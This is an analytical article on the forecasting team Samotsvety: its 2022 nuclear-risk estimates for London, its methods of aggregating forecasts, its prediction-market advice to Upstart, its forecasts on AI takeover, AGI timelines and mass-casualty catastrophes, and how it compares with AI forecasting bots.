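The other factor was the earlier estimate of 0.38% a year. Luisa Rodríguez calculated it in 2019 by taking a plain average of several forecasts. The geometric mean of odds would have given 0.13%. Yagudin and Sempere argued that a lower starting point should lead to a lower final estimate, which could explain a further difference of 1.5 to 3 times. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate "a bit".

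But this correction does not fit his calculation, because he got 0.10% by multiplying 5% by 25%, without using Rodríguez's average. The two sides' figures for this step also differed only by a factor of 1.6, so correcting it could not narrow the gap by more than that. Even if Scoblic fully conceded both points, his estimate would be about 85 micromorts, three and a half times the team's. The remaining difference comes entirely from the figures for London, where his was 65% and the team's was 18%.

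The team defended its 18% separately. It listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places such as London. Someone who knew nothing would give each 25%, and the team went lower for escalation because both sides would want to avoid losing their capitals. Scoblic replied that the answer depended on the list, since splitting containment into many smaller outcomes could make escalation look very unlikely. He added that fear of losing weapons on the ground gives each side a reason to strike first, even when neither wants a war. He is right about the list, so the 18% rests on the forecasters' judgement, as his own 65% rests on his.

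The team took some comfort from the review, noting that experts tend to be more pessimistic than forecasters. In Rodríguez's collection, superforecasters' estimates were about ten times lower than experts'. The disagreement was therefore familiar, but that doesn't show which group was right.

### The October update

By the autumn Russia was losing ground and had announced the annexation of Ukrainian territory. On 3 October Samotsvety (2022) published new forecasts from seven people, this time with every individual answer. The question now had three steps, each of which had to happen within a month of the previous one, so the result covers one to three months. The table shows the team's aggregates beside those produced by two other methods from the same answers.

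| Step | Range of answers | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds, all seven | Team's figure, extremes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 0.1% to 27% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 0.001% to 30% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| A weapon hits London | 0.2% to 99.85% | 30% | 22% | 14% |
| All three | | 0.21% | 0.011% | 0.019% |

The team rounded its result to 0.02%, compared with its March estimate of 0.012% for one month. It also gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. In a WIRED article that Samotsvety quotes, Sempere put the new risk to a Londoner at about 40 micromorts. The advice was to stay for now, but to leave if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

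Plain averages of the same forecasts give a risk eleven times higher than the team's estimate. The gap is nearly as large as the disagreement with Scoblic. Most of it comes from one forecaster, whose three answers (27%, 15% and 40%) multiply to 1.6%. The most worried forecaster dominates a plain average, and the least worried dominates an untrimmed geometric mean.

Dropping the extremes reduces both problems without removing them. The Samotsvety update gives the example of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, where the geometric mean of the middle three is 10. If the 0.1 were missing and no other low number replaced it, the result would be 31.6. With the real forecasts, leaving out one of the seven people and repeating the team's method likewise changes the result, which ranges from 0.008% to 0.064% depending on who is left out.

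The team discovered by accident how much a single forecast could change the aggregates. A reader noticed that some of the aggregates did not match the individual answers, and Sempere found that he had left out the last forecast. He corrected the figures on 4 October. The team then warned that each forecast had a large effect because there were so few, and said it was looking for more. By 19 October it considered the estimates somewhat out of date, and the extra forecasters Sempere had asked gave lower estimates.

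Publishing the individual answers also let other people check them. Dan Keys, a commenter on the EA Forum, found that four of the seven forecasters had given several answers that were implausible or hard to reconcile. Some thought escalation beyond Ukraine was more than ten times as likely within a year as within a month, although the first weeks should be among the most dangerous. Most gave direct estimates of London's risk for October alone that were higher than their answers to the three separate steps implied. The aggregate of the direct estimates was 0.066%, over three times the 0.019% from the steps. Keys concluded that averaging mostly filtered out answers that people had not thought through.

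Sempere replied that this was a drawback of working quickly, as an emergency team does, and that dropping the extremes removed the worst answers. The second point is only partly true, because two of the monthly escalation forecasts that Keys found suspicious, 0.13% and 1%, were among the five that the team kept.

The update also misreported Scoblic's forecast. It said he had given a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, and therefore about a 3.2% chance of a strike on London, but his 5% was for a conventional war within a year. His actual figures imply a monthly chance of about 0.07% for London, almost fifty times lower.

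In a footnote, Sempere worried about how far his own numbers had moved since March. A good forecast already allows for what might happen next, so it should be as likely to rise as to fall, and a large jump may mean that the earlier number was too confident. He thought the team should perhaps stay closer to 50%. Other members answered that the earlier forecast had covered only March, and that the war might have gone one of the worse ways it could have. Sempere also regretted not listening more to a former senior US official, who had told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year.

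### What the absence of nuclear use can show

London was never hit, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year. The absence of nuclear use in Ukraine is only weak evidence that the team's 16% forecast was too high. Two forecasts can be compared by the probability each gave to what happened. A 1% forecast gave a 99% chance of no nuclear use, and the team's forecast gave 84%, so the outcome favours the 1% forecast by only 1.2 to 1. Even between the highest and lowest forecasts within the team for that question, 42% and 0.5%, the outcome favours the lower one by only 1.7 to 1.

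A crowd forecast from the same weeks shows that one such question can settle little. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), the INFER crowd's final forecast was 7.71% for the month from 6 October. The answer was no, which gave the crowd a Brier score of 0.012. The team's 5.3% would have scored 0.006, but its question did not include tests, so a lower number was appropriate anyway.

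Peace is better evidence against high estimates of nuclear risk, especially when it lasts through many crises. One commenter on the March forecast thought that the Cuban missile crisis alone had carried at least a 20% risk of nuclear war, and that the overall risk since the 1950s had been above 50%. With ten crises at a 20% risk each, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would have been about 11%. Another commenter concluded that most close calls were probably less dangerous than they looked.

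In March 2022, Samotsvety's figures implied a 0.012% monthly chance of a nuclear strike on London, and Scoblic's implied 0.068%. Both put the chance of a month without a strike above 99.9%, so observing such a month barely helps show which estimate was more accurate. If the risks stayed constant, it would take about 450 years without a strike to favour Samotsvety's figure over Scoblic's by 20 to 1.

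## Work for clients and published forecasts on AI and catastrophe

The nuclear forecasts are one of six projects that Samotsvety lists as its own work. The others are its AI risk forecasts, a report on prediction markets, an app that shows Good Judgment Open users how well their probabilities match results, a round of small grants, and a piece on what limits the influence of crowd forecasts. Only the prediction market report was for a named company, the lender Upstart.

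### Advice to Upstart

Upstart, which runs an AI lending platform, was interested in forecasting methods, particularly prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of $0.54 then implies a 54% chance. A company can open a market to its own staff on whether a project will finish on time, and an engineer who knows the deadline is unrealistic might bet against it without having to tell a manager.

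*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) found plenty of published evidence that corporate prediction markets are accurate. At Siemens, traders correctly predicted that a software project would be late, even though the company's planning tools suggested it could be on time. A market at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the company's own process. A study of three firms found that the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than experts' forecasts.

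Most companies nevertheless stopped using the markets after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended along with its collaboration with Caltech academics, and Google's ended after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues thought the academic literature was too optimistic, because researchers have an incentive to make their subject look promising and rarely write up why they moved on.

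They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than they were about the reasons. One possible reason is that a forecast has little value unless it changes a decision, and a manager who learns that a project will be late may have no better plan. Trading also takes staff time, which the three roughly estimated had cost Google $1.5 million in wages, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. It can also hurt morale, since an employee who bets on a delay has a reason to want one. The economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of prediction markets, thinks companies dislike them because they expose hypocrisy. Sempere thought high costs and weak results were more likely explanations, since companies readily buy software that forecasts sales or supply chains.

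All three advised Upstart against a company-wide market, but they disagreed about how much other companies' experience proved. Sempere argued that if the markets were worth the trouble, Google and Microsoft would still be using them. Yagudin answered that many good management techniques go unused, and Lifland was unsure. The three wrote the report in October 2021 and published it at the end of December. In between, Google started a new internal market, which weakens Sempere's argument.

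They also suggested cheaper methods. Lifland would have started with the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, read each other's reasons and forecast again. Sempere liked a version in which software turns everyone's probabilities into bets, so that people with good records gain influence without having to trade. Yagudin was open to small contests among engineers and data scientists, such as on how useful a new source of data would be.

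For questions that didn't require inside knowledge, they recommended outside forecasters. A Metaculus tournament cost about $1,000 to $5,000, while Polymarket, a public betting market, needed $500 to $3,000 per question to attract traders. They also listed Samotsvety as an option, so they had an interest in the comparison. But they described the team as "less formidable" than Good Judgment and said it had less capacity, though it was cheaper. Within a year, Lifland was arguing that Samotsvety was more accurate than superforecasters.

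The published report leaves out some details about Upstart. The team has not said what Upstart paid or whether it took the advice.

### Other clients and prices

Samotsvety publishes no prices or client reviews, but Sempere does for his own consultancy. On an older, undated page titled *Consulting*, he listed prices of $2,000 for ten hours and $15,000 for a hundred, and told people who wanted specific forecasts to hire Samotsvety instead. By November 2026 he had removed that suggestion. He now charges $2,000 to $5,000 for a forecasting workshop and $30,000 to $100,000 to evaluate an organisation's impact.

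The reviews on Sempere's page, which advertises his services, are favourable. Jaime Sevilla, who leads the AI research institute Epoch, hired him to review an article on AI and forecasting and praised his speed and insight. Stafforini, who is himself a member of Samotsvety, commissioned an evaluation of an online encyclopedia and praised the evaluation's rigour. Neither man was reviewing a forecast by the team.

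An anonymous donor, not a client, provided the $10,000 for the small grants. *We are giving $10k as forecasting micro-grants* (Sempere, 2022) offered them to people building forecasting tools or modelling difficult questions. Epoch and the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, also asked the team for AI forecasts. The team hasn't said whether either paid.

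### The AI risk forecasts of September 2022

Lifland mentioned in a book review that almost all the team's forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. He had expected them to be much more sceptical. A reader asked for the numbers, and the FTX Foundation separately sent three questions, so Lifland surveyed the team on both.

Eleven members answered. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. He also calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining the team. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

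| Question | All 11 | The five newcomers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems take control while pursuing goals that people did not intend. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The FTX Foundation defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. The first two questions in the table are conditional on no other catastrophe coming first, which helps explain why transformative AI got a higher probability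 than AGI.

The newcomers thought advanced AI slightly more likely by 2100 than the full group did, but much less likely to end in disaster, so the two groups disagreed mainly about how dangerous AI would be. Individual estimates for takeover varied so widely, with one person at 3% and another at 91.5%, that the 25% figure is not a consensus. *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* did not include the forecasters' reasons because the forecasters lacked time to write them up.

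One objection was that the risk figure was about ten times Metaculus's. Lifland gave Metaculus little weight because its scoring rewards quick forecasts on many questions and anyone with an account can take part. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as it takes to read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read and discussed it over several weekly meetings, and about five had some expertise in AI.

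This is a good reason to distrust Metaculus's figure, but it doesn't show the true risk is higher. People who spend weeks on a report about AI risk may already have been more worried than average. The newcomers' lower estimate suggests the team's background mattered, although even 14% would be more than five times Metaculus's figure.

Superforecasters also gave much lower estimates in the XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risks. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* listed reasons to prefer their forecasts: there were more superforecasters, and the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. In Samotsvety's favour, the commenter guessed that its members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. Being good at predicting other forecasters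 is only indirect evidence of being right about AI, so the tournament does not show whose forecasts are better. Sempere (2023) pointed out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that two groups of good short-term forecasters can disagree about AI just because of who is in them.

### The timelines update of January 2023

Epoch wanted new numbers for a review of forecasts about when transformative AI would arrive. According to issue #7 of the newsletter *Future Matters*, the review covered five model-based forecasts and five judgement-based ones, and Epoch's staff weighted each by how much they trusted it.

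Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI differently from the year before, as a system that can pass a demanding Turing test. Judges try hard to tell the AI from human participants, who are in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. To pass, the AI must seem more human than at least a third of the human participants to at least half of the judges. The team told forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition, since judges might still detect an AI that was already extremely capable and valuable.

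Eight members gave forecasts. On average, they put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Individual answers for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, a much narrower spread than for takeover. Members also gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The average was 2041, but six members chose a year between 2034 and 2039. The other two chose 2050 and 2060, which pulled the average up.

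The published intervals measure how much the forecasters differed from each other, and the team calculated them as if the answers followed a bell curve. The average year by which the forecasters gave AGI a 90% chance of having arrived is 2164, with a 95% interval from 2008 to 2320, which starts 15 years before the forecast was made. The average leaves out two forecasters whose probability never reached 90% because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI altogether.

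The team's odds of AGI had about doubled in four months. In September it had given a 32% chance by late 2042, and now it gave roughly 50% by 2041. It described the earlier numbers as "a bit lower" and attributed the increase to more time to think, experience with the latest AI systems and news of Microsoft's talks to invest in OpenAI. The new definition probably also contributed, since an AI could pass for a person before it transformed the economy.

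Sempere took part in both AI forecasts but had stronger doubts about such forecasting than the group expressed. Samotsvety noted that its record came mostly from questions that resolved within a year, while Sempere suspected that forecasters had not thought of the way AI would actually develop. He called it a "Faustian bargain" to trust people's long-term AI forecasts because their short-term ones had been accurate.

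### The catastrophe forecasts of October 2024

In its next set of forecasts, Samotsvety (2024) compared AI with other dangers. Seven members estimated the chance that each danger would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. The categories overlap, so a world war fought with AI weapons would count under war, world war and AI.

| Cause | Probability | Range | Method |
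|---|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 18% to 40% | Aggregate |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% | Aggregate |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% | Aggregate |
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% | Aggregate |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% | Aggregate |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% | Aggregate |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% | Aggregate |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% | Best model |
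| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% | Best model |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | not given | Best model |

The detailed section of the same post gives 25% for war and 15% for a world war. The figures in the table fit if each list is missing its lowest forecast (18% for war and 5% for a world war). Some questions, including those on climate change and biological weapons, had only three respondents.

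The team began its pandemic forecast by counting four pandemics in the past century that were deadly enough to qualify. That base rate implies a 33.5% chance of another within ten years (1 - (1 - 4/100)^10). Most of the forecasters gave lower probabilities, and the reasons listed include better medicine and lessons from Covid-19.

The AI answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. This time the team kept the extremes, but dropping them would only have raised the result from 10% to 11%. A plain average would have been 17%. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it did not:

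0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

That estimate included wars fought with AI. Another forecaster's estimate kept moving between 0.2% and 20%, a 100-fold range, wider than the 40-fold gap between the group's highest and lowest answers.

The team used a single best model where it had enough physical or historical data to build one. For solar storms, it gave a 4.1% to 11.3% chance that the next decade would bring one at least as large as the Carrington event of 1859, the standard example of an extreme storm, and a 0.01% to 10% chance that such a storm would kill a million people. Multiplying the two, with each range treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, gives the range in the table. The published 0.2% matches the mean of the resulting distribution. The median is about 0.02%, and the mean is higher because it includes a small chance of a very high risk.

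The 11.3% is probably too high. The team used Laplace's rule for an event that has happened once in 165 years, which gives 2/167 a year. But it started counting in 1859 because the storm happened then, so it should have counted only the years since, which had no storm of that size. That gives 1/167 a year, or about 6% a decade. This correction matters much less than the uncertainty about how many people a storm would kill. The team's range for that spans a factor of a thousand, so a "best model" can depend on judgement almost as much as an aggregate does.

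The forecasts were meant to help Sentinel decide what to watch. Sempere wrote that Sentinel had concentrated on unexpected events, and that he was struck by how likely war was and how little attention it got in his circles. He also came to see solar storms as less dangerous because of the exercise. In a reply to the EA Forum version, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, one person called the work "pretty casual" and said that someone could easily put in 10 or 100 times the effort. That seems fair, and it matters most for the questions that only three people answered.

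### The team and its founders since 2024

The October 2024 forecasts were still the newest item on Samotsvety's list of posts in February 2026. The team published three posts in 2022 and two in 2023. It still invites consulting requests on its home page, so it may be doing private work, but it has published very little since early 2023.

Some of Samotsvety's forecasting has moved to Sentinel, where members follow current events and update their estimates of the chance of a large catastrophe. When they think a risk is high enough, they alert a second team responsible for emergency response. In April 2026 Sentinel was still publishing a newsletter. To produce it, Sentinel searches millions of news items for warning signs and discusses what it finds with its forecasters. Sempere runs Sentinel alongside his consultancy.

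Lifland has concentrated on AI. He worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop over the following years. Yagudin was running a research organisation called Arb Research in May 2023, the date of his latest profile in Samotsvety's *Team achievements*.

### Competition from AI forecasters

AI systems can now do much of what made Samotsvety unusual. In July 2026, ForecastBench's organisers reported that the best systems in their continuing test of AI forecasts had matched superforecasters. In Metaculus's comparison for summer 2026, professional forecasters beat the top bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither comparison tested Samotsvety as a team, so it may still be better than the bots, but any lead is probably much smaller than its old lead over the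 Foretell crowd.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best general-purpose models are also improving by about 0.9 points per question each month in tournaments of this kind. If the scales are comparable, that rate would close a gap of 0.26 points in about nine days. Good supporting software, which can include tools for searching the news, added another 5 to 11 points to the top bots' scores in autumn 2025.

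This changes what a client would need to buy from a human team. In 2021 Yagudin and colleagues wrote that human forecasts stayed expensive, while software could produce extra forecasts cheaply but only on narrow subjects such as sales. AI forecasters can now answer a much wider range of questions cheaply, and Metaculus' *Work With Us* already offers organisations automated forecasts on political, business and technological questions. Competition from AI probably did not cause Samotsvety's silence, since the team's publishing had slowed well before the bots became this good.

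Human forecasters may still be better at deciding what to ask. Sempere argued in 2023 that forecasts are most useful when someone needs them to make a particular decision, and that a detailed report containing predictions is often more useful than the predictions alone. The Upstart report was this kind of work. The bots' results also come mainly from questions that resolve quickly, so a client with a long-term question, such as the chance of AI takeover by 2100, still faces the problem Sempere described.
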